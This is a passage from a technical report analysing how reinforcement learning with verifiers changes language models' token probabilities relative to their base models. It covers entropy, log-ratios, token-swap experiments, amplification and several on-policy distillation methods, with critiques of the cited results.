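Combining entropy from one paper with a KL divergence from another would not be reliable either. Xu et al. and Jin et al. start from the same model and train on the same collection of problems, yet one reports an initial entropy of about 0.25 and the other 0.37. Different averaging methods can produce such gaps. Suppose one response has 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.02, and another has 2,000 tokens with an average of 0.10. The mean of the two response averages is 0.06, while the mean over all tokens is 0.084.

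Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, offers a rougher test. The base model's perplexity on the trained policy's responses directly measures the cross-entropy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) computed it for Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with reinforcement learning, using 16 responses from each model to two AIME 2024 problems. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's own perplexity range, so their average surprisal per token under the base model was lower than that of many of the base model's own responses.

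*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* tracked the same quantity during training and found that the policy increasingly wrote responses with low perplexity under the base model. Park and colleagues found a similar shift among correct responses to AIME 2025 problems. The cross-entropy therefore seems to shrink along with the entropy, so the relative error falls more slowly than it would if only the entropy shrank.

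These results give a rough lower limit on the error. Before training, the policy is the base model, so the starting entropy is the average surprisal of the base model's own responses. If the trained policy's responses have no higher average surprisal under the base model, the cross-entropy is at most the starting entropy, and the relative error is at least the remaining share of entropy shown in the table.

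The error would be at least 5% for GRPO with four updates per batch and at least 7% for Park and colleagues' run. These figures would double if the cross-entropy had also fallen to half the starting entropy, but the average log-ratio would still be mostly base surprisal. For *ReToolSQL*, Verma's agent and GRPO with one update per batch, the minimum error is between 25% and 37%, which is too large to treat the average log-ratio and base surprisal as the same. All of these figures assume that the perplexity results carry over to other models and tasks, which is least certain for the search agent and the database queries.

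The assumption can't hold for the run with the raised clipping bound. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, so it must be at least 0.539 nats per token for this run, and the base model's average surprisal must be higher on those responses than on its own. For the error to be below 10%, the cross-entropy would have to exceed 5.4 nats per token. The base model would then give a typical token a probability of less than half a percent, which is hard to believe of a model that solves mathematics problems in ordinary prose. Base surprisal is therefore a poor approximation to the average log-ratio for this policy, even though the policy was trained with a verifier and is about as accurate as the collapsed ones.

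## What do token-by-token comparisons find?

Averages over whole responses don't show where a trained policy is nearly deterministic and where it still gives several tokens substantial probability. Two studies from March 2026 compare trained models with their base models one position at a time, then swap tokens between the models to see which differences affect accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* selects positions by how much the next-token distribution changed, and *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* selects individual tokens by their log-ratio. The two papers come from the same team at Alibaba and share seven authors, so they are not independent.

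### Most positions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* found a Jensen–Shannon divergence close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the *DAPO* model and more than 98% for SimpleRL, both trained from Qwen2.5-32B. Results were similar for other base models and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

This measurement misses some changes. Before computing the divergence, the paper keeps only each model's likeliest tokens, up to a total probability of 70%, because the models also sampled that way. If the base model gives a token 0.7 and the trained model gives it 0.99, it is the only token left in both distributions, so the divergence is zero. But its log-ratio is 0.35, so a hundred such positions would add 35 nats to a response's log-ratio while counting as unchanged. The changes were also sparse when the paper used estimates of the full distributions, so truncation isn't the main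 reason for the sparsity.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from *DeepSeek-R1* changed many more positions, so not every kind of training produces sparse changes. But the fine-tuning used no verifier and trained on another model's text, and either difference could explain the result. Sharpening without a verifier would also barely change positions where the model is already confident. Raising token probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing moves a token from 0.99 to 0.99999999, which produces very little divergence.

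How much training changes the model's predictions depends on the base model's entropy. At positions where the divergence between the base and trained models was below 0.1, the base model was mostly confident already. Above 0.1, SimpleRL mainly changed predictions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also overrode many confident predictions. The upper clipping bound seems to explain part of this difference. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a bound of 28% led to more changes at confident positions than a bound of 20%.

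The run with the 20% bound changed fewer positions than the run with the 28% bound, but its largest changes were larger. Its trained model usually ended with low entropy at the changed positions, so the surprisal approximation should work well there. The model trained with the 28% bound stayed less certain at the positions that changed, so more of its own surprisal remains in the log-ratio.

Verma also found that training changed almost only the uncertain tokens in Qwen3-14B. The comparison used 2,048 tokens that the base model generated by always choosing the most likely token. The result is partly a ceiling effect, because a token that already had a high probability under the base model can't have a large positive log-ratio. For such a token, a log-ratio near zero shows only that training didn't make it much less likely.

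### Reordering the base model's candidates

At positions with a divergence above 0.1, training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* finds that the trained model's top-ranked token was also the base model's at around 30% of these positions. It was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of them for *DAPO* and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Its base probability was below 0.01 at only about 5% of these positions for *DAPO* and at almost none for SimpleRL.

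In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) recorded where a trained model would have preferred a different token in the base model's own solutions to MATH500 problems. In four pairs of models, this happened at 1% to 4% of positions, and the preferred token's average rank in the base model was between second and third. The paper reports that this token was always among the base model's top five, but its table lists exceptions at up to 0.12% of positions.

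Reordering the base model's top tokens can produce large log-ratios without any unusual token. The second-ranked token has a probability of at most one half, so its surprisal is at least 0.69 nats. The third-ranked token has a surprisal of at least 1.10 nats. If a policy becomes deterministic and settles on the second-ranked token, the log-ratio is at least 0.69, even if the base model gave the top two tokens almost equal probability. The log-ratio can't exceed about 4.6 for the roughly 95% of *DAPO*'s top-ranked tokens that have a base probability of at least 0.01.

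Raising the probabilities at one position to a power never changes their order, so token-by-token sharpening can't explain the reordering. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses could, because it also depends on how concentrated the continuations are. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base. On AIME 2024, approximate sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 gave 9.6% accuracy, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for a model trained with GRPO. On AIME 2025, power sampling gave 13.8%, ordinary sampling 9.6% and the GRPO model 22.9%, but always taking the base model's most likely token did about as well as power sampling.

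Some of the shortfall may come from the sampler, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Even so, sharpening alone seems unlikely to explain the trained model's choices on these problems.

### Swapping tokens in both directions

To test whether the changed positions matter, *Sparse but Critical* lets one model write a solution and takes a token from the other wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. Forward swaps insert the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, and reverse swaps do the opposite. The table shows how many tokens had to change before accuracy roughly reached the other model's level.

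| Trained model and problems | Swap | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| *DAPO*, AIME 2024 | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| *DAPO*, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | above 14% |
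| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | below 4% |
| *DAPO*, AIME 2025 | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | above 33% |
| *DAPO*, AIME 2025 | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | below 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Adding the trained model's choices at these positions to the base model's solutions produces the accuracy gain, and removing them from the trained model's solutions eliminates it, which shows that these choices cause the gain.

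A swap also affects everything written after it, so changing a small share of tokens can change the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues measured this with their own method, which uses the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differ. They replaced only about 4% of tokens, but the average response grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504.

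The base model's substitutes in the reverse swaps were mostly plausible, and many meant the same as the tokens they replaced. *Sparse but Critical* concludes that equivalent wordings can still lead the model to different reasoning. A verifier doesn't directly reward wording, but the trained policy may have become better at continuing from its own phrasing, as in the earlier example of "so" and "hence". The paper doesn't separate equivalent swaps from the rest, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from them.

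The choice of comparison also matters in swap experiments. Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's token at every disagreement and matched its accuracy exactly. But both models always wrote their most likely token, so this procedure necessarily reproduces the trained model's output. The match confirms that disagreements are rare but adds no causal evidence. As a control, they inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20, which didn't help. Most of these would have been much less plausible than the trained model's choices, which ranked second or third.

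Zhang and colleagues have a fairer control. On 120 AIME problems, their replacements raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. The responses with replacements all began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, and just forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. When they kept this opening but used the base model's favourite at later disagreements, accuracy was 14.7%. The 3.7-point gap between this control and the full replacements therefore depends on using the trained model's choices instead of the base model's favourite.

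### Choosing tokens by their log-ratio

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* tests a method that samples each token from the base model and computes its log-ratio. If the log-ratio is below a threshold, the method replaces the token with one sampled from the trained model. The paper runs this test on AIME 2024 with three trained models: the *DAPO* model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and UniReason-14B.

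Replacing around 10% of tokens or fewer was enough to match or nearly match the trained models' accuracy. For *DAPO*, replacing 8.8% of tokens gave an accuracy of 52.0%, compared with 52.6% for the trained model. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, replacing 10.8% matched the trained model's accuracy of 46.1%, and for UniReason, replacing 5.4% came within a percentage point of the trained model's 54.6%. Choosing positions by KL divergence required more replacements, and choosing them by entropy required more still. Choosing them at random was much less efficient than any of these methods.

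Training made most of the discarded tokens less likely, so they are rejected tokens, which the surprisal result doesn't cover. The thresholds that matched the trained models were −0.5 for *DAPO* and UniReason and −0.3 for Open-Reasoner-Zero. At −0.5, the method replaces any token whose probability has fallen by more than 39%. It treats a token at −0.6 the same as one at −12, so it doesn't test whether the size of a log-ratio means anything.

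The log-ratio also has an advantage over entropy and divergence that is unrelated to reward. Suppose the base model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Their log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. The log-ratio rule replaces the token only if the base model drew the second one, which happens half the time, so the first token appears in 95% of cases. A rule based on entropy or divergence doesn't depend on which token the base model drew, so if it selects this position, it always replaces the token, even when the base model drew the first one. The first token then appears in 90% of cases.

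In *Sparse but Critical*, about a third of the replacements chosen by divergence for *DAPO* on AIME 2024 were unnecessary because they left the token unchanged. The divergence threshold selected 410 tokens per response (11.9% of all tokens), but only 280 (7.8% of all tokens) changed.

Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up text generation, uses the same ratio. A fast model proposes a token to which it gives probability π0 and a slower model gives probability π. The method accepts the token with probability π/π0, or always if the ratio is above one. After a rejection, it samples a replacement from the tokens to which the slower model gives more probability than the fast one. This reproduces the slower model's distribution exactly, with the fewest possible changes at each position.

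The log-ratio is therefore an efficient way to make any model imitate another. If training had rewarded wrong answers, the same rule would make the base model answer wrongly. The replacement test shows that the log-ratio finds the tokens on which the two models differ, and the accuracy gain shows that those differences matter. Neither result shows that the log-ratio measures how much reward each token earned.

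### Low probability in both models

The same paper grouped the tokens in *DAPO*'s solutions by log-ratio. The tokens with the largest log-ratios were less probable than the others in both models. Words such as "combine", "simplify", "wait" and "think" were common among them.

The tokens' low probability under the base model fits the surprisal result, but any token with a large log-ratio must have a low base probability, whatever the training rewarded. Their low probability under the trained model is more informative, because a deterministic policy would give them a probability near one.

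These tokens also don't come from positions where the trained model was nearly certain of another token. The model sampled only from its most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 70%, so it always wrote any token with a probability of at least 0.7. Any token it wrote with a lower probability therefore came from a position where no candidate reached 0.7 and the entropy was at least 0.61 nats. The log-ratio of such a token is at least 0.36 nats below its base surprisal, and the gap grows as the token's probability falls. So even *DAPO*'s largest log-ratios are not simply base surprisal.

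This is consistent with the rising entropy in Jin and colleagues' run of the *DAPO* recipe. A model trained with the usual 20% bound might look different, but the paper doesn't report this grouping for such a model.

Both papers also tried giving certain tokens more weight during training. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* gave more weight to tokens with a low probability under the current policy, as a stand-in for a high log-ratio. Average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.1% to 43.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 44.3% to 46.8% for Qwen3-8B-Base. But a method that gives more weight to high-probability tokens reached 43.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though it used a lower clipping bound.

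In *Sparse but Critical*, giving more weight to tokens whose distribution was changing fastest raised accuracy from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving more weight to those changing slowest raised it almost as much, to 44.9%. These experiments therefore don't show which tokens are responsible for the improvement.

### Amplifying the log-ratio

If the log-ratio points towards better reasoning, one might improve the trained model by moving further in the same direction. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* does this while the model is writing, with the distribution

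π_extra(y) ∝ π(y) × ( π(y) / π0(y) )^γ,

where y is a candidate for the next token and γ is 0.05 or 0.1. The method samples from this distribution only where the token first drawn has a log-ratio below the threshold. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 when the base model writes the rest of the solution.

| Trained model | Trained model alone | Replacement without amplification | Replacement with amplification |
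|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 52.6% | 51.7% | 55.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 46.1% | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| UniReason | 54.6% | 54.1% | 55.8% |

Amplification also raised accuracy when the *DAPO* model wrote the rest of the solution, from 52.5% to 54.0% when the method intervened on 1.8% of tokens and to 55.3% at 5.2%. Intervening on 20% gave no further improvement. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, amplification did slightly better than replacement alone for all three models.

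The gains in the table are probably somewhat inflated, because each model's gain comes from the best of ten combinations of threshold and γ, all tried on the same 30 problems. Nine of the ten combinations beat the trained model for *DAPO*, but only four did for Open-Reasoner-Zero. With 32 attempts per problem, sampling alone could produce a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The result for *DAPO* looks reliable, but the other two gains are small enough to be uncertain.

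When training with a reference penalty has reached its optimum, amplification gives the policy that training would have reached with β divided by 1 + γ, which earns more reward. This doesn't apply to the *DAPO* model, because it was trained without a penalty.

The paper also proves that, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for each response, some positive γ never lowers the expected reward. The proof assumes that training uses the natural policy gradient, which changes each logit in proportion to the response's advantage, regardless of how often the response appears. All correct responses to a prompt then have the same log-ratio, as they do at the penalised optimum. The proof therefore assumes a case in which the log-ratio equals the reward, up to a scale and a constant.

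Amplification can raise accuracy even when the log-ratio is a poor measure of reward, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the log-ratio matches the verifier's reward. The nearly collapsed policy in the four-response example writes B 97% of the time and A, C and D 1% each. Amplification with γ = 0.1 raises its accuracy from 99.0% to 99.4%, because the wrong response, A, loses probability. C and D also lose about a third of their probability, although they are correct.

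Amplification has little effect at positions that are already close to deterministic. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and a single alternative has the rest. If the trained model gives the token 0.99, amplification with a γ of 0.1 raises it only to 0.994. If the trained model gives it 0.6, the same amplification raises it to 0.63. Most of the effect must therefore come from positions where the log-ratio is still well below base surprisal.

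Part of that increase is ordinary sharpening. Raising the trained model's probabilities to the power 1.1, without using the base model, would raise the same token's probability from 0.6 to 0.61. The paper doesn't compare amplification with this simpler change, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the base model.

### The comparison with base surprisal

Neither of the March 2026 papers compares the log-ratio with base surprisal alone. *Sparse but Critical* selects positions only by Jensen–Shannon divergence. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares the log-ratio with each model's entropy, three versions of KL divergence, and random selection.

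Base entropy is the closest measure to base surprisal because it is the average base surprisal at a position, but it doesn't depend on which token the model drew. It also identifies many of the important positions without using the trained model. Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's token wherever base entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, which affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one of the four pairs and came close in another.

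A direct comparison would select tokens from the trained model's own solutions, once by log-ratio and once by base surprisal, and replace the same number each time. If accuracy fell equally, using the trained model's probabilities would be no better for finding important tokens than using base surprisal alone. One could also compare tokens with similar base surprisal but different log-ratios.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses this kind of matching for a different score, which divides credit among the tokens of an agent's actions. In successful actions, replacing high-surprisal tokens lowered performance by 4.8 percentage points more than replacing low-surprisal ones. Among tokens with similar surprisal, replacing high-scoring tokens lowered it by 10.2 points more than replacing low-scoring ones, so the score contains information that surprisal doesn't. The paper uses the agent's own surprisal,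 not a base model's, and the result comes from a single training seed.

For one token, we can roughly compare its log-ratio with its effect on success. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, starting with "Alright" raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. In the filtered base distribution, a token's log-ratio is the log of the factor by which it raises the base model's chance of success, which here is about 0.28 nats. (This pools all 120 problems, whereas the formula applies to each one separately.)

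The trained model almost always begins with "Alright", so the word's actual log-ratio is close to its surprisal under the base model. The word's effect on accuracy would justify a log-ratio of 0.28 nats, but the actual value would be that low only if the base model began about 76% of its responses with "Alright". Zhang and colleagues say the base model's openings vary and often go straight into a calculation. If it began with "Alright" 5% of the time, the log-ratio would be 3.0 nats, more than ten times the justified value.

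## Can the log-ratio of one model train another?

The token swaps required both models during generation. A harder test is to use their log-ratio to train a third model, without the verifier, and then have that model generate text on its own. Several groups tried this in 2026, and it often works, even when the third model is already better at math than the other two. But the teacher in the best-known result still had high entropy, so we can infer little from that result about the log-ratio of a collapsed policy.

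### Distillation on the student's own writing

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the older version, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, so it doesn't practice continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and training moves its next-token distribution towards the teacher's at every position. The student therefore gets feedback on each token, whereas a verifier only scores the response as a whole.

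Let π be the teacher, π0 the teacher's base model and σ the student. On-policy distillation minimises KL(σ‖π), the average of log σ − log π over the student's own responses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract log π0 to get

−KL(σ‖π) = average of log(π/π0) − KL(σ‖π0),

where the average is again over the student's responses. The right-hand side is the penalised objective from the start of the report, with the log-ratio as the reward and β = 1. Ordinary on-policy distillation therefore already trains the student on a log-ratio. But π0 cancels, so the identity holds for any model in that role, including one with no connection to the teacher. A student can learn from this reward whether or not it has anything to do with a verifier.

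The choice of π0 starts to matter if one changes the penalty. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, penalise divergence from the student's own starting point, σ0. Their method, Direct-OPD, maximises

average of log(π/π0) − α KL(σ‖σ0),

and the best student is σ0 × (π/π0)^(1/α), rescaled to sum to one. It keeps the student's own preferences and adds the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher. If the teacher were at the penalised optimum, the best student would be σ0 exp(r/(αβ)), rescaled, which is what penalised training on the verifier itself would have produced.

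The implementation departs from this objective by crediting each token only with its own log-ratio and ignoring those of later tokens. At the penalised optimum, the log-ratios from any point to the end of a response would add up to the verifier's reward divided by β, minus a term that depends only on the text before that point. The log-ratio of a single token measures how much that token changes the small base model's chance of success. Training could therefore penalise a step that only the larger student can finish.

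The student also rarely reaches an answer during training, because Feng and colleagues cut off its responses at 2,048 tokens, while the teacher's responses average 4,000 to 5,000.

### A weak teacher and stronger students

The main teacher is JustRL-1.5B, made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned on reasoning text from *DeepSeek-R1*. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. For the second teacher, QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 72.5%. The table shows the results of training three students with the teachers' log-ratios.

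| Teacher | Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| JustRL | Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |
| JustRL | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| QuestA | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 59.0% | 36.8% → 43.1% |
| QuestA | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3% → 61.2% | 39.5% → 44.0% |

R1-Distill-7B is the most informative case because it scored higher than the JustRL teacher before training. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered its score to roughly 50%, about the teacher's level. Direct-OPD used the same teacher but subtracted the base model's log-probabilities, which raised the score to 63.1%.

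Imitation doesn't seem to explain the gains either. Feng and colleagues compared the student's 16 most likely tokens with the teacher's at each position. The overlap grew when the two models came from the same family and stayed lower when they didn't, but accuracy still rose in the second case.

The transfer also takes little compute. Each run in the table took 300 steps, and the Qwen3-1.7B run took about four hours on eight A100 processors. Feng and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-7B directly with reinforcement learning, which took about 320 hours on 32 processors for 1,500 steps. The same number of steps on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 160 hours. Transferring the small model's log-ratio after 600 or more steps gave R1-Distill-7B higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than direct training reached in a comparable time.

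### No penalty and no collapse

Feng and colleagues justify the method with the closed-form identity, treating the teacher as the penalised optimum for "some latent reward". As we saw, any pair of models fits that description if the reward can be anything. We can't tell whether the latent reward is the verifier's reward without knowing how the teacher was made.

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained with GRPO and a 0/1 verifier for 4,380 steps, with no reference penalty or entropy bonus. Feng and colleagues also trained their own teachers for the comparison with direct reinforcement learning, and list a KL coefficient of 0.0 for all of them. None of these teachers had a β, so the identity doesn't apply to them. Direct-OPD's adaptive penalty is therefore better understood as a way to handle a reward of arbitrary size than as a way to handle the teacher's unknown β, which is the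 reason Feng and colleagues give.

The JustRL teacher's entropy didn't collapse. He et al. raised the upper clipping bound to 28%, as in *DAPO*, and late in training entropy ranged from 1.0 to 1.6 nats per token, mostly between 1.2 and 1.4. The highest final entropy among the GRPO runs in the earlier table was 0.539. Base surprisal was already a poor approximation to the average log-ratio in that run, where the cross-entropy would have to exceed 5.4 nats per token to bring the error below 10%. For the JustRL teacher, it would have to exceed 12.

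In two variants of the run, entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. One added a penalty for long responses, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% for the main recipe. The other also used a more lenient verifier and levelled off at 45%. Neither variant would have been a collapsed teacher, and Feng and colleagues used the main model instead.

The log-ratio also includes changes that have little to do with mathematics. The JustRL run cut responses off at 15,000 tokens, so a solution that was unfinished at that point counted as wrong. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average response length fell from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000. A student trained on the log-ratio would learn to write somewhat shorter responses, along with anything that improves the reasoning.

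QuestA is harder to place. He and colleagues list it as using no entropy control, so it may have kept less entropy than JustRL.

### More log-ratio, less accuracy

If the log-ratio were the verifier's reward, a student that scored higher on it should also solve more problems, at least until some other factor interfered. Feng and colleagues tested this by varying the length of the training responses and the strength of the penalty.

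They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on responses of up to 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens. To measure how much training had changed each student, they took 64 long responses and, at every position, averaged the teacher's log-ratio over the student's most likely tokens. The running sum of this average drifted downwards for the untrained student and was higher for every trained one across all 16,000 or so positions. Training on the first 2,000 tokens had therefore changed the student's token probabilities much later in a solution.

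The student trained on 6,000 tokens moved furthest in the direction of the log-ratio but had the lowest accuracy, 45.6%, compared with 48.8% for the student trained on 2,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that the later part of a long response is unlike anything the small teacher would write, so the log-ratio there is large but unreliable.

The penalty had the same problem. A weak penalty could let the student drift into text that was improbable under both the teacher and its base model, while a strong one kept it from following the teacher at all. The best α differed between students and teachers, and a higher average log-ratio sometimes went with better accuracy and sometimes with worse. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training, raising it by 1% whenever the average log-ratio over the student's candidate tokens is positive and lowering it by 1% whenever that average is negative,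 within limits of 0.5 and 2.5. This pushes the average reward towards zero, whereas training with a verifier would normally try to raise its score.

### Large ratios between tiny probabilities

*Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one way in which the log-ratio becomes unreliable. Suppose the student is choosing between two tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and its base model gives them 0.5 each, so the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. Now suppose both models put almost all their probability on other tokens. The teacher gives the original two 0.0008 and 0.0002, and the base model gives them 0.0005 each. The log-ratios are the same, even though reinforcement learning has barely changed what the teacher would write in this case.

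The general proof works the same way. If the teacher and its base model both give the student's candidates a total probability of ε, and assign the same probability to every other token, then ε cancels from every log-ratio, so Direct-OPD's update stays the same as ε approaches zero. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the teacher and its base model is proportional to ε, so it approaches zero too. In the example, it falls from 0.051 to 0.00005 nats.

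A small divergence also guarantees that little has changed, because no token or set of tokens can have gained or lost more probability than the square root of twice the divergence. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the positions in each response by this divergence and train only on the 10% where it is highest, a method they call S²D-OPD.

They tested both methods on 93 problems from competitions held after the student models were released, so this is a useful check on Direct-OPD by a different group.

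| Student | Before training | JustRL, Direct-OPD | JustRL, S²D-OPD | QuestA, Direct-OPD | QuestA, S²D-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3% | 36.4% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4% | 56.5% | 56.7% | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 35.6% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 37.6% | 38.6% |

Direct-OPD's gains carried over to new problems, but the strongest student gained little or nothing. S²D-OPD did better than Direct-OPD in seven of the eight settings and tied in the other, scoring 0.95 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.54). Each setting had only one training run, so the interval covers variation between problems but not between runs. The table also uses the best checkpoint from each run, chosen using older problems. By step 300, Qwen3-4B trained with Direct-OPD and the JustRL teacher had fallen below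 its starting accuracy on those older problems.

A further experiment traced the harm to the positions with the lowest divergence. Zhao and colleagues split the positions in each response into ten equal groups by divergence and trained a separate Qwen3-1.7B on each group. The model trained on the highest-divergence group reached a peak accuracy of 52.9% on the older problems, compared with 51.3% for training on every position and 51.2% for a random tenth. The models trained on the three lowest-divergence groups ended below the untrained student, and performance broke down completely for the lowest two.

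At the penalised optimum, the log-ratio reflects a token's effect on success, so even positions with little divergence should give weak but correct guidance. The harm suggests that these teachers are far from that optimum. The small base model's chance of success may also poorly predict the larger student's at such positions, which would cause harm even with an ideal teacher.

One position in a Qwen3-1.7B solution shows how a rejected token can dominate. Reinforcement learning had lowered the probability of the digit "5" from 0.12 to 0.00002. The resulting log-ratio, about −8.7, was the largest in absolute size among the response's 8,192 positions, even though the two distributions differed by only 0.12 of their probability and the position fell below S²D-OPD's cutoff. If training had left "5" at 0.002, the teacher would have behaved almost identically, but the log-ratio would have been −4.1.

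The divergence doesn't measure whether a change was for the better. In another solution, which Zhao and colleagues picked by hand, the student was about to state whether 6 is odd or even. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of "odd" by 0.41 and lowered that of "even" by 0.12. S²D-OPD kept this position and rewarded the mistake. Reinforcement learning had also raised the teacher's probability of continuing with "Wait" after "odd" from 0.01 to 0.71, so the teacher may often recover. A student that learns both habits might recover too, but the log-ratio of "odd" still doesn't measure correctness.

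### Going beyond the teacher

Yang and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by λ, which changes the weight of the reward instead of the penalty. The best student then has the same form as the amplified distribution in the last section, with γ = λ − 1. Ordinary distillation has λ = 1. They call the method ExOPD when λ is larger than 1, and its training target lies beyond the teacher.

The teachers were versions of Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on mathematics or code, again with a KL coefficient of 0.0. The student was Qwen3-4B without this training. On four mathematics benchmarks, the teacher averaged 46.0%, the ordinary student 46.5%, and the student with λ = 1.25 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's average only to 46.9%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell.

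The advantage over ordinary distillation shrank from 1.5 points to 0.5 when the teacher had trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500. Amplification can do less when the teacher is nearly deterministic, so the smaller advantage could be an early sign of entropy collapse. But the advantage on code didn't shrink (1.3 points before, 1.4 after), and Yang and colleagues don't report the entropy of either teacher. The advantage may also have shrunk because a better teacher leaves less room for improvement.

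Amplification helped even when the log-ratio did not come from reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher and the smaller student's own starting point as π0, so the log-ratio compared two models of different sizes, neither trained from the other. ExOPD still beat ordinary distillation by 2.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and by 2.7 for a 4-billion-parameter one. When they had the teacher's own base model, using it as π0 gave better results than using the student's. An accuracy gain alone therefore doesn't show that the log-ratio is a reward from training.

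The amplified students wrote longer responses, and the length grew with λ. Yang and colleagues suspect a length bias in the log-ratio, like the one in *LaSeR*. A collapsed teacher would have such a bias, because base surprisal accumulates with every token. But ExOPD, like Direct-OPD, credits each token only with its own log-ratio, so later tokens don't add to its reward. The teacher already wrote longer responses than its base model, and amplification may exaggerate that difference.

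Yang and colleagues attribute the instability at λ = 1.5 to tokens with excessively large log-ratios, which the student learns to favour. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, try to prevent this by varying the amplification from token to token. Every token keeps the ordinary training signal towards the teacher, but the extra signal is stronger where the student already agrees more closely with the teacher. If the teacher's probability for a token is 10% above the student's, the token gets about half of the full extra signal. If it is 50% above, the token gets about one millionth. A second control reduces the extra signal for a whole batch when its log-ratios are large.

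REOPD's gain over ExOPD was tiny. On mathematics, ordinary distillation scored 46.28%, ExOPD with λ = 1.25 scored 47.47% and REOPD scored 47.66%. REOPD's lead over ExOPD amounts to about seven more correct answers out of 3,840 sampled solutions, and sampling alone could give each score a standard error of up to 0.8 points. On code, REOPD scored 63.45%, ordinary distillation 62.55% and ExOPD 61.72%, but ExOPD with λ = 1.5 scored slightly higher than REOPD, at 63.60%. The best λ therefore differs between code and mathematics, although the two teachers came from the same model.

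With a fixed λ, the distance between the teacher and the student's amplified target depends on the size of the log-ratios, so it can be small at one position and large at the next. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) sets a maximum KL divergence, ε, between the target and the teacher at every position, and weakens the amplification wherever it would exceed that limit.

This also limits the damage from rare tokens. Fang and colleagues prove that if the teacher gives a set of tokens a total probability of ρ, the target can give it at most (ε + log 2)/log(1/ρ). For ρ of one in a million and ε = 0.1, the bound is 5.7%, and the exact maximum is about 1.2%. Without a limit, doubling the log-ratio of the nonsense token "NetMessage" from the earlier example would raise its probability from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁴. Fang and colleagues suspect that exaggerated scores for such tokens also contribute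 to the long responses by encouraging repetition.

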